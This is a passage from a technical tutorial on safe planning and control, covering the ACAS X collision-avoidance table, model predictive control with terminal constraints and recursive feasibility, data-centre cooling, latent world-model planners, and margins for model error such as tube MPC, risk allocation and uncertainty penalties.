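- the aircraft's own vertical speed
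- the other aircraft's vertical speed
- the previous advisory
- the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation

Climbing and descending hardly affect the last variable, so the table can use it in place of all the horizontal variables, including bearing, heading and speed.

In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random and the pilot takes a random time to respond. The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a much smaller penalty.

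Because the time to loss of separation always decreases, the algorithm can compute the policy in one backward pass. It starts at time zero, when the altitudes determine whether there is a collision, and works backward one step at a time, finding the value of every advisory at each step. In 2012, with up to 10 million states, this took about 10 minutes on one processor thread and produced a table of about 300 MB.

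Some of the results would have been hard to write as rules. If the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and still some way apart, the best choice can be to wait until it is clearer which will end up higher. In a simplified version of the model, the best policy also gives no advisory in the last five seconds, because by then neither climbing nor descending would help and an advisory would only add a penalty.

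### Looking up an action when the state is uncertain

The aircraft's sensors do not give an exact state, so ACAS X works with a set of possible states and their probabilities. It averages the table's cost for each advisory over these states and picks the lowest. Suppose the other aircraft may be slightly above or slightly below, and the table contains these costs (the numbers are only for illustration):

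| Advisory | Other aircraft above | Other aircraft below |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 50 | 5 |
| Descend | 5 | 50 |
| None | 20 | 20 |

If the chance that the other aircraft is above is 60%, descending has an average penalty of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 50 = 23, so the system gives no advisory. At 80%, the average falls to 14, and the system advises the pilot to descend.

This method, called QMDP, is fast but approximate. It computes the table's values as if the system will know the exact state from the next step on, so it never chooses an action to learn more about the state. For a system that receives new measurements every second whatever it does, this is probably a small loss.

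ACAS X can also add costs during flight, for example to discourage descending near the ground. When both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, one chooses its advisory first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". If the other has ACAS X, it puts a large cost on every advisory that would break this instruction. With several aircraft nearby, ACAS X looks up the costs for each one separately, takes the highest cost for each advisory and chooses the advisory for which this is lowest. A table covering three aircraft at once would be far larger.

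### How it compares with TCAS

Developers test the table on encounters simulated with an *encounter model*, a statistical model of how aircraft behave when they come close to each other. Katz and colleagues describe one built from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States. One part of the model generates the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another generates their later movements. These are more realistic than the random accelerations used to compute the table, so the test can reveal some errors in the planning model.

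For Europe, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) used a similar model based on more than 12 million flight hours of radar data. The simulated encounters represented about 30 billion flight hours. When pilots followed their advisories, ACAS Xa had a safety benefit of 16% to 24% over TCAS. When one pilot did not, as at Überlingen, the benefit was about 47%. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

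TCAS did better than ACAS Xa in a few respects. It was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. It also gave an advisory in 97% of very close encounters, against 85% for ACAS Xa. In all of these encounters where ACAS Xa gave no advisory, the aircraft converged very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety.

The table is optimal only for the penalties its designers chose. Katz and colleagues report that the developers spent 15 months tuning the system, repeatedly simulating it and adjusting its logic. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) gives the limits set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The risk of a near mid-air collision must be at most 18% of the risk without any system if the other aircraft is unequipped, and at most 4% if it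 is equipped. In effect, the developers optimised with penalties and used simulation to check whether the result met these constraints.

### Slow deployment

ICAO has accepted ACAS X as an alternative to the current TCAS, according to *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. FlightGlobal reports that the EU has since changed its rules to let larger passenger aircraft carry either system. But no aircraft had ACAS Xa in service by June 2026, according to AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026). The manufacturer ACSS told AIN that it expected the system to arrive between 2035 and 2040, because the United States will require it only on entirely new aircraft types. ACSS plans to certify versions for uncrewed aircraft in 2027 and for helicopters around 2029.

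A collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, could speed this up. It happened at an altitude too low for TCAS to give advisories. US accident investigators have recommended fitting ACAS X to new and existing aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and studying whether it could give advisories at lower altitudes. In November 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed on requirements for ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*).

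### Too many states, or the wrong model

ACAS Xa fits in a table because five variables are enough. Katz and colleagues needed seven for the 2022 study of advisories to speed up or slow down. Their grid had 71 distances, 121 bearings, 121 relative headings, 94 speeds for the aircraft itself, 4 for the other aircraft, 4 previous actions and 10 times, or about 15.6 billion states. Storing a four-byte value for each of four actions in every state would take about 250 GB. Even this required a very coarse grid for some variables, including time steps of 10 s instead of 1 s. Neural networks can compress such tables, but the designer has to check that the network still gives the right advisories.

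A coarse grid also changes the problem being solved. Omidi and colleagues modeled their ship on a grid, rounding each simulated movement to the nearest grid point. They note that their guarantees hold for this finite model and do not automatically carry over to the original continuous system.

Errors in the model are harder to notice, because the table looks complete even when the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose that driving fast in Far leads to a crash 6% of the time instead of 2%. The table still lists fast as the best action, with a cost of 3.36, but its true cost is 1 + 0.06 × 20 + 0.94 × 2 = 4.08, more than the 4 for driving slowly. The policy from the linear programme crashes in 3% of runs, although the calculated rate is exactly 1%.

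If the risk depends on how icy the yard is, the designer can add tyre grip to the state, but this makes the table larger.

Evidence that the model is wrong therefore has to come from outside the table. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched simulations of ACAS X prototypes for the most likely paths to a near mid-air collision. During a nine-month trial in American airspace, developers found they had to change the traffic-alert logic and adjust the software that tracks other aircraft. The European encounter data came mostly from 2015 and 2016, so EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa in service for risks that were not present in those years. Such monitoring is practical because TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every climb or descend advisory they issue, and regulators and researchers collect these messages.

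## Replanning at every step over a short horizon

A stored table like the one in ACAS X needs an entry for every state the system might reach. Model predictive control (MPC) plans only from the present state, so it can handle hundreds of variables. But it plans only a limited number of steps ahead, and it has to finish each calculation before the next action is due.

### The problem and the loop

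At each step, the planner looks for actions a₀ to aₙ₋₁ that

minimise g(s₀, a₀) + g(s₁, a₁) + … + g(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + h(sₙ)

subject to

s₀ = the state just measured

sᵢ₊₁ = f̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) at every step

sᵢ in S and aᵢ in A at every step

sₙ in Z

Here g is the running cost, h is the cost of the last state, f̂ is the model, S is the set of permitted states, and A is the set of permitted actions. The last line is the *end condition*, which requires the plan to finish in the end set Z. A plan is *admissible* if it meets all these conditions.

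For the vehicle, a horizon of 1 s is 10 steps of 0.1 s. The running cost could be (d − 2)² + 0.1b², which penalises distance from the 2 m mark and hard braking. The planner then repeats four steps:

1. Measure distance and speed.
2. Solve the problem for the next 10 braking levels.
3. Apply the first one for 0.1 s.
4. Discard the other nine, or keep them as a first guess for the next solution, and start again.

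### Why the last state matters

Suppose the planner has no end condition and the vehicle is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Under full braking it travels 7.5 m in the next second, so the planner finds an admissible plan, although the vehicle needs 10 m to stop. Even if the vehicle brakes fully from then on, the planner runs out of admissible plans 0.4 s later, and it hits the wall about a second after that.

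The repair is to require that the last state be recoverable:

dₙ ≥ vₙ²/10

From 9 m, full braking leaves the vehicle 1.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, where it needs 2.5 m to stop, so no plan is admissible and the planner detects the problem immediately. The condition is more useful earlier, at 10.5 m, where the planner with a 1 s horizon in the first section braked too late. Every admissible plan from there now starts by braking at about 2.5 m/s² or more. A 1 s horizon is now as safe as a 2 s one, because any state from which the vehicle can reach a recoverable state without crashing is itself recoverable.

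An earlier section described how to compute such sets. A simpler end condition requires the vehicle to be standing still, but with a 1 s horizon this rules out every plan at speeds above 5 m/s, even 100 m from the wall. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023) note in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* that this choice can drastically shrink the set of states from which the planner works. They add that a long enough horizon makes the end condition unnecessary, but that designers generally don't know how long it must be.

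### Recursive feasibility

*Recursive feasibility* means that if the planner finds an admissible plan now, one will exist at every later step. The standard proof assumes that Z is control-invariant and lies inside S.

Suppose the plan a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ is admissible and leads through the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The planner executes a₀, and the system moves to s₁. Now drop a₀ and consider the plan

a₁, a₂, …, aₙ₋₁, a′

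where a′ is an action that keeps the system in Z when it starts from sₙ. Such an action exists because sₙ is in Z and Z is control-invariant. The new plan passes through s₂ to sₙ, which all lie in S, and its last state is in Z. It is therefore admissible, and the same argument applies at the next step, and so on forever. For the vehicle, a′ is full braking, or staying put once it has stopped.

The proof only requires the planner to find an admissible plan, not the best one. It doesn't show that the vehicle ever reaches its target, since standing still 20 m from the wall is always admissible.

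The proof's main assumption is that the model is exact and nothing disturbs the system. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, where full braking is the only admissible plan, and the brakes deliver 4.9 m/s² instead of 5. After 0.1 s, the vehicle needs 2 cm more than the remaining distance to stop, so no admissible plan exists. Robust versions of MPC, which the next section covers, keep a margin for such errors. The proof also fails if the constraints change, for example because a pedestrian steps into the road, or if the solver doesn't return an admissible plan in time.

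Another common problem is that Z is only approximate. Even if every state in an approximate set is recoverable, the set may not be control-invariant. In the earlier grid example, the vehicle at speed 3 and four cells from the wall must brake to speed 2, which leaves it two cells away. If a learned set includes the first state but not the second, the vehicle has to leave the set, although it can return one step later by slowing to speed 1.

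Lunardi and colleagues designed a planner for sets of this kind. When a plan passes through the set at some step, the next plan must pass through it at the same moment, which is now one step closer. The planner also penalizes plans whose last state is outside the set. Whenever the last state is inside, the hard condition moves back towards the end of the horizon. They prove recursive feasibility if the system can always return to the set within n steps and the penalty is large enough. In simulations of a robot arm, this planner avoided violations in more tests than one with an ordinary end condition or one with a longer horizon and no end condition.

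### When no admissible plan exists

If the solver finds no solution, the planner can keep following its last admissible plan. Lunardi and colleagues have a second processor compute a path from the last state of that plan to a standstill while the robot moves towards that state. This is safe if every state in the end set is recoverable, the model is exact and the second computation finishes before the robot arrives. The end set doesn't have to be control-invariant.

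The other common remedy is a slack variable ξ. For the vehicle, the planner adds wξ to the cost and relaxes the end condition to

dₙ + ξ ≥ vₙ²/10, with ξ ≥ 0

When the vehicle is 9 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 m/s, the smallest possible slack is 1 m, and only full braking achieves it. The vehicle still crashes, but at the lowest possible speed.

The form of the penalty affects whether the planner uses slack it doesn't need. Suppose each metre of slack would lower the rest of the cost by 10. With the linear penalty wξ, once w is above 10, the planner uses no slack unless it can't meet the end condition without it. With a quadratic penalty of 100ξ², it uses 5 cm even when it doesn't need any, because the penalty on the first few centimetres is so small. The threshold of 10 is the Lagrange multiplier of the end condition. It changes from state to state, so designers usually choose a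 much larger weight.

Slack in the end condition removes the guarantee. The planner always finds a plan, but the plan may lead out of the recoverable states, and Lunardi and colleagues point out that this can cause real violations. Slack is safer on constraints that the system can break without lasting harm. *DataCenterGym* (Pathak, Biswas and Roy, 2026) gives a general formulation for data centres that keeps both kinds of constraint. In its simulator, the maximum temperature is a hard limit, and computers slow down at a lower threshold.

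### Solvers

| Method | Type of model | How it handles constraints | Does the proof still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic programme | Linear | Meets all linear constraints or shows that no plan can | Yes |
| Constrained gradient-based optimisation | Smooth | Meets them if it converges, but can miss admissible plans | Only with a fallback plan |
| Gradient descent with penalties | Smooth, including neural networks | Enforces action limits exactly and penalises other violations | Only with a fallback plan |
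| Cross-entropy method | Any that can simulate a plan | Clips actions, then discards or penalises plans that violate other limits | Only with a fallback plan |
| Model predictive path integral control | Any that can simulate a plan | As above, but averaging can create new violations | Only with a fallback plan |

A *quadratic programme* has a quadratic cost and linear constraints. If the cost is also convex, a solver can reliably find the best plan. The vehicle's equations are linear, but its end condition is not. For speeds up to 10 m/s, the designer can replace it with the linear condition d ≥ 2v, which also defines a control-invariant set. At 10 m/s, this requires 20 m instead of 10 m. Using two linear conditions, d ≥ v and d ≥ 2v − 5, reduces the distance to 15 m, and adding more brings it closer to 10 m.

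For nonlinear models, gradient-based methods start from one plan and improve it step by step. They may stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the starting plan often determines which side it takes, even if that side turns out to be blocked.

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) needs no gradients. It samples plans from a normal distribution, scores them with the model, fits a new distribution to the best ones and repeats. A typical setting draws 300 plans in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 simulated plans per decision, and keeps the best 30 from each round. Narrow constraints make it hard for CEM to find admissible plans. If one random plan in 1,000 is admissible, there is a 74% chance that the first 300 contain none.

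*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) averages the sampled plans, giving a plan with cost C a weight proportional to exp(−C/λ). For costs of 10, 12 and 20 and λ = 2, the weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. If the three plans start by braking at 4, 3 and 0 m/s², the vehicle brakes at about 3.7 m/s². Averaging is dangerous when good plans differ in kind, since averaging a plan that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right gives a plan that drives straight into it. CEM has the same weakness if it executes the mean of its best plans.

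A fallback based on the proof works with any of these solvers. The planner keeps the previous plan, shifted by one step and with a′ added at the end. It checks each new plan against all the constraints and executes the shifted plan if the new one fails. Recursive feasibility then doesn't depend on the solver, but it still depends on the model and on an end set that the planner can check.

### Cooling a data centre

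*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's test of MPC with a learned model on the server floor of a large data centre. Dozens of cooling units blow air past pipes of chilled water and into the aisles between the servers. The controller sets the fan speed and water valve of each unit.

The linear model predicted temperatures and air pressures from the last five measurements, taken 30 s apart, and from the server load, the water temperature and the settings of nearby fans and valves. To collect data, the controller changed every fan and valve setting at random for three hours. It kept each setting within a range that past operation had shown to be safe and limited how much each could change in one step.

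These experiments were more useful than a much larger set of ordinary records. A model trained on a week of data from the old controllers had 56 times as much data, but its controller kept temperatures and pressures further from their targets and, under similar conditions, cost more to operate. The old controllers had held conditions so steady that their records contained little about what would happen if a fan or valve moved.

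Every 30 s, the planner optimised about 1,200 variables by gradient descent and applied only the first step. It set hard limits on the range and rate of change of the fans and valves. Each variable passed through a function that could produce only permitted commands, so the optimiser could not break these limits. The planner had no end condition and set no hard limit on the temperature of the air reaching the servers, only penalising the temperature's squared distance from a target. The formulation therefore offers no proof that the air stays below a given temperature, even though avoiding excessive temperatures was one of the aims. In the test of the best model, temperature and pressure were both close to target in about 86% of the data.

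MPC cost 6% less to run than the old controllers when it had the same type of temperature target, and 9.3% less when it directly controlled the air reaching the servers. These figures come from about a day of operation for each version of MPC and a week for the old controllers, and include only periods when conditions were close to target. The old controllers were cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the water was cool. Lazic and colleagues put the potential saving at about 9% and say longer experiments are needed to measure it precisely. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, cite a cost reduction of 17.9%, but that figure is the fall in the quadratic objective the planner minimised, not in money spent.

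Google announced a different system for its data centres the same year, saying it was moving from AI recommendations to autonomous control (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's cooling as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it may have been predictive control. It does count live trials in two commercial buildings with the company Trane, where a learned agent chose targets for the existing controllers and handed control back to them whenever it had no safe action.

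Jadhav and Liu also cite energy savings of 14% to 21% from a learned policy in a production data centre in 2025. In their own simulation of the cooling system of Frontier, a US supercomputer, optimisation saved 30.1% of energy without limits on how quickly settings could change and 27.8% with them, so protecting the equipment reduced the savings only slightly. But few results come from real facilities. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examined 28 studies of control methods, of which only five had reached physical hardware or a production facility and 18 used simulation alone. Studies also measure savings against very different baselines, so their figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

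### Planning in learned latent spaces

Robots that plan from camera images use the same loop with a learned model. Most of the planners below, like DINO-WM, compare the predicted final latent state with the encoding of a goal image, and they often search with CEM.

This objective omits much of the MPC problem. It has no failure set or end condition, and a plan that bumps into someone scores as well as one that doesn't if both end in the same image. It also doesn't check whether the steps in between are possible. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) addresses this last gap by inferring which action would have caused each predicted transition and comparing it with the action in the plan.

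These planners work well for nearby goals but fail on distant ones, partly because prediction errors accumulate and partly because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon. With three choices per step, there are 243 five-step plans and about 850 billion 25-step plans.

Singh (2026) argues in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* that the way a planner measures distance to the goal can limit it even when its model predicts well. He tested LeWorldModel, a small model that learns from images, in a simulated environment with two rooms and a door. The planner reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away, although the model's predictions were still good 75 steps ahead, three times as far as the planner looked. The planner scored plans by latent distance, which is the distance to the goal in the model's internal representation. This stopped rising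 with real distance beyond about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the score.

Singh replaced the latent distance with a network that estimates how many steps apart two images are. Success on the distant goals rose to 98%, without any change to the model. With the original developers' less accurate version of LeWorldModel, the same approach raised success only from 14% to 34%, because the network had to work from predicted latent states that differed from those of real images. Success reached 70% with a simpler measure, based on the position decoded from the latent state. All these results come from one toy environment. Better prediction can also help in that environment. In *Beyond the Next Step* (2026), training a model to predict over varying numbers of steps raised success at 100 steps from 36% to 68%, though these figures are for the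 best of three planners in each setting.

In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in other tasks. They used latent distance to judge which of two neighbouring positions in a maze was closer to the goal. Six moves from the goal, this was right only 59% of the time, and doubling the planning horizon did not help. Their method links recorded images into a graph, finds the shortest route to the goal and has the planner aim for a point a few moves along it. This raised success on goals 200 steps away from 13% to 85%, but it needs recordings that cover the route.

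In tasks with objects, latent distance also gave too much weight to the robot. Misplacing only the hand by 5 cm produced a latent distance 2.6 to 14 times as large as leaving only the object out of place. A planner could therefore score well by moving the arm to where it appears in the goal image and leaving the object behind.

### Planning on several time scales

Hierarchical planners choose intermediate goals themselves. An upper model predicts the result of a sequence of actions in one step, and its planner searches for a few such steps that lead to the goal. The first predicted state becomes the target for a lower planner, which chooses individual actions. Both planners replan as new images arrive. Pathak and colleagues use a related division in their data-centre simulator, with a longer horizon for temperatures than for assigning jobs to computers.

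*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compared one-level and two-level planners on a real robot arm. To move a cup, the arm must first make a detour that takes it further from the goal image, and the one-level planner never succeeded. The two-level planner succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. Its failures came mainly from errors in judging depth and from near misses.

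The table compares success on Push-T, a simulated task in which the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position. The first two rows come from the same paper. The others come from *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026), which adds an upper level to LeWorldModel.

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, one level | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| DINO-WM, two levels | 89% | 78% | 61% |
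| LeWorldModel, one level | 94% | 53% | 18% |
| LeWorldModel, two levels | 89% | 39% | 15% |

For LeWorldModel, adding a level made the results worse. Caselli and colleagues found that CEM chose combinations of upper-level actions unlike any in the training data. The upper model predicted that these would end almost exactly at the goal, but the intermediate states were poor targets for the lower planner. When the lower planner was given real intermediate states from recordings instead, success at 50 steps was 73%, so it was not the main problem. Keeping the upper search close to action sequences from the training data raised success to 64% at 50 steps and 33% at 75. Fixing all the intermediate goals at the start worked best at 50 steps, while continuing to choose new ones worked best at 75.

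*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own latent space. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and required less computation. The upper levels kept the robot's position but lost most of the detail about its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. This made it easier to measure progress through the maze. Three levels did badly on Push-T, probably because the recordings were too short to give the top level enough training data.

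Losing detail could make planning unsafe. In another environment, a second object moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place, and its position also faded from the upper levels. If that object were a pedestrian, the upper planner could choose a route through them. The lower planner would have to avoid the collision, and its objective would need a constraint that these planners do not yet have.

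## Leaving a margin for what the model gets wrong

The guarantees for replanning assumed an exact model. Learned models have errors, and search makes those errors more dangerous because the planner picks plans by their predicted results. Suppose a checker based on the model misses 1% of unsafe plans. If the planner tries 100 unsafe plans that score well, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 500 such plans, it is 99%.

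### Model exploitation

*Model exploitation* occurs when the optimiser chooses plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. It can happen even with a good model. Suppose many plans would all stop the vehicle at the same distance from the wall, and the model's predictions for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The best-looking of 100 plans then appears about 1.25 m better than it is, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 1.9 m better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank two policies in the wrong order.

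Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often plans succeed as the search goes on. They gave a DINO-WM model 148 tasks of moving through a door between two rooms, ran the cross-entropy method, and executed its current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the tasks that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

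Gradient-based search has the same problem. A step that lowers the predicted cost may lower the true cost or just make the model underestimate it more. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) followed such a search from 720 states of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The real distance to the planner's subgoal, measured in latent space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. Over the 90 steps, the amount by which the model underestimated this distance rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

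The same model was still useful for judging plans it had not helped to optimise. It picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time, but the best of eight plans from the gradient search only 12% of the time, which is no better than chance. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to propose plans like those in the recordings and used the model only to choose among them. With 100 proposals, the remaining distance was 20.2, lower than the gradient search achieved at any point they measured.

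*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns for several planners on a simulated navigation task. All of them overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 with a horizon of 10 steps and by 2.41 to 2.56 with a horizon of 30. A planner that combined gradients with sampling did not overestimate the return any more than one that used sampling alone.

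Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by checking, much as ACID does, that the planned actions match the predicted states. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%. But such a check only makes the planner less likely to choose a bad plan. It doesn't measure how wrong the chosen plan may be, so the designer still needs a margin to allow for that error.

### From a probability to a distance

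Suppose the error in the vehicle's predicted position follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance of touching the wall at a given step is at most δ if the planned distance is at least

σ × z(1 − δ)

where z(1 − δ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability δ. For σ = 0.5 m and δ = 1%, z is 2.33 and the margin is 1.16 m. The planner can treat this as an ordinary constraint on the planned position.

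To keep the risk of a 20-step run within 1%, the designer can allow 0.05% at each step. Then z is 3.29 and the margin is about 1.65 m.

These margins depend heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If the designer knows only the standard deviation, the margin that works for every distribution is σ√((1 − δ)/δ), which is 5 m for a 1% limit and 22 m for 0.05%. Real errors usually require a margin between the normal margin and this one. An occasionally icy road, for example, produces many more large errors than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

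### Giving more of the risk to the steps that need it

Equal shares waste most of the allowance. Suppose the vehicle brakes fully from 10 m/s and stops after 20 steps, 1.65 m from the wall. For most of that time it is so far away that a 0.5 m error hardly matters. The actual risks add up to about 0.13%, not the allowed 1%.

In the late 2000s, Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams developed methods that let the planner choose each step's share of the risk. One of them, *iterative risk allocation*, alternates between finding the best plan for the current shares and moving risk from steps where the plan has room to spare to steps where the constraint limits the plan. The total risk allowed stays the same, and the plan never gets worse.

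This lets the vehicle stop about 1.35 m from the wall. The last step gets a risk of about 0.35% and the one before it 0.3%, while the first 14 steps together need less than 0.001%. Like equal sharing, the method counts a failure several times if it lasts for several steps.

### Tubes

A fixed plan needs a margin that grows, because nothing corrects the errors along the way. *Tube MPC* plans for the corrections too. The planner computes a nominal plan, with states ζᵢ and actions vᵢ, as if there were no errors. The vehicle then applies

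aᵢ = vᵢ + K(sᵢ − ζᵢ)

where K determines how strongly it corrects a deviation from the plan. The *tube* is a set around the nominal states that the real state cannot leave as long as every one-step error stays within a known bound.

Suppose the vehicle can drift up to 5 cm further from its planned position at each step (ignoring speed). Without correction, it can be 1 m off after 20 steps and 2 m off after 40. If feedback removes a fifth of the deviation at every step, the largest possible deviation E satisfies E = 0.8E + 5 cm, so the vehicle is never more than 25 cm off.

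The planner then tightens the constraints. It keeps the nominal plan 25 cm further from the wall than the real vehicle has to stay, and reserves some braking power for the feedback. If corrections can take up to 1 m/s², the nominal plan may brake at no more than 4 m/s². From 10 m/s, it needs 12.75 m to stop, including the 25 cm margin, compared with 10 m for a planner that assumes its model is exact.

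Tightening the constraints preserves recursive feasibility despite the model's errors. The nominal plan never included those errors, so the rest of it is still admissible at the next step, and the real state is still inside the tube around it. The terminal set has to be tightened in the same way. The guarantee depends on the 5 cm error bound being correct.

### Scenarios

When there is no simple bound, the designer can sometimes sample what might happen. In *scenario* methods, the designer draws many samples, for example of brake strength and road slope, and requires one plan to work for all of them. If the planner has only one number to choose, such as where to start braking, 299 independent scenarios are enough for 95% confidence that the plan fails on at most 1% of new draws. With 20 numbers to choose and a convex problem, the same guarantee takes about 2,800 scenarios.

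That is often too many for a planner that has to act within a fraction of a second. Bao, Abbas and Mohammadpour Velni (2023), in *A Learning- and Scenario-based MPC Design for Nonlinear Systems in LPV Framework*, draw possible models from a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each of its weights. They group similar models into a few representative scenarios and assign each scenario a probability, chosen to preserve the main statistics of the full sample. The planner minimises the average cost over the scenarios, but its safety constraints have to hold for the worst model in a surrounding tube.

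Scenarios protect only against what the sampling distribution contains, so Bao and colleagues have to assume that their learned distribution contains the true dynamics with high probability.

### System level synthesis

In basic tube MPC, the designer fixes the feedback rule in advance. *System level synthesis* (SLS) chooses the feedback and the plan together. It describes the feedback by its effects:

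sₖ − ζₖ = sum over earlier steps j of Φ(k, j)wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the error at step j, and Φ(k, j) describes how much of it is left at step k. A matching set of responses describes the corrections to the actions. The margin at step k is the sum of the sizes of these responses, each multiplied by the largest possible error.

With the feedback rule above, the responses are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so 5 cm errors require a margin of 5 + 4 + 3.2 = 12.2 cm after three steps. SLS can instead correct strongly when the vehicle is near an obstacle and gently when it has plenty of room. Because the deviations depend linearly on the responses, optimizing the responses is much easier than searching for K directly. For a nonlinear model, the planner uses a linear approximation around the nominal plan, and the margin should also cover the error this introduces.

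### Penalties on uncertainty

Reinforcement learning has mostly used a simpler defence. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a policy on predicted transitions and replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̂ − λu

where u is the model's estimated uncertainty about the transition and λ is a weight. The policy then prefers actions whose results the model can predict well. If λu is always large enough to cover the harm that model error could do, the penalised return is a lower bound on the real one. In practice u usually comes from an ensemble, which gives no such assurance. MOReL, from the same year, makes transitions above an uncertainty threshold end the run with a low reward.

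The *conservative and adaptive penalty* of Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues (2022) adds the model's uncertainty to the predicted safety cost, because a penalty on reward does not keep safety costs within a budget. The method also raises the weight on that uncertainty when real costs are over budget and lowers it when they are under.

*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes MUARL, a 2026 planner that applies a similar idea while the agent is acting. MUARL extends TD-MPC2 with evidential learning, in which one network estimates both the randomness of an outcome and the uncertainty from lack of data. It plans by MPPI with separate penalties for predicted safety costs and model uncertainty, and adjusts both through Lagrange multipliers. In a simulated driving task, it detected unfamiliar situations much better than a stochastic ensemble did. On standard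 navigation tests, it had lower safety costs than the comparison methods and performed competitively on the task itself.

None of these penalties bounds the model's error. Suppose a late-braking plan gains 1 point of reward and the networks in an ensemble disagree about the brakes by 0.2 m/s². With λ = 4, the penalty is 0.8, which is less than the gain, so the planner brakes late. The calculation doesn't show whether the vehicle might stop 10 cm or 3 m past the predicted point, and the penalty doesn't depend on where the wall is.

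In *Learning from World Feedback*, uncertainty penalties raised a navigating robot's collision rate from 26% to 34%. Uncertainty was almost unrelated to the risk of collision, with a correlation below 0.15. It can be low for a motion that takes the robot close to a wall and high for a harmless one in open space. Replacing the penalty with signals tied to collisions, such as the distance measured by lidar or a network trained on past crashes, reduced the rate to between 1% and 14%.

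The uncertainty estimate can also fall as the model's predictions get worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) made 50-step predictions with Dreamer-type models on four simulated movement tasks. Predictions that started in unfamiliar states soon drifted back towards familiar latent states. The ensemble's disagreement fell to normal levels, while the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. The models also overestimated rewards, probably because the familiar states were mostly ones where the trained policy did well.

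*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal calibration to set the threshold above which uncertainty is too high. This gives the threshold a statistical meaning, but the uncertainty still doesn't measure how far the system is from failure.

### Planning from camera images with calibrated margins

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) combines conformal calibration with system level synthesis in a planner called SLS². It builds on *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026). The planner works entirely in a learned latent space, where distances and obstacles have no obvious meaning, so it needs three calibrated quantities.

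The most important quantity is the size of the model's one-step error e. Some directions in latent space are harder to predict than others, so SLS² measures the error by eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where Σ describes the error's typical size in each direction. Calibration gives a limit q on this number, and the errors within the limit form an ellipsoid. If a plan of T steps is allowed a total failure probability of δ, each step is allowed δ/T. SLS then computes how errors from this ellipsoid spread along the plan and how far the feedback can contain them.

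The second is the region of familiar latent states described earlier, which must contain the whole tube. Finally, a small classifier predicts whether a latent state violates the safety constraint. Its threshold is set using held-out images of violations so that it catches a chosen share of them.

The tests used three simulated tasks, with 35 runs of SLS² on each. A two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a robot had to keep its gripper below 9 cm while moving a cube, and two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle.

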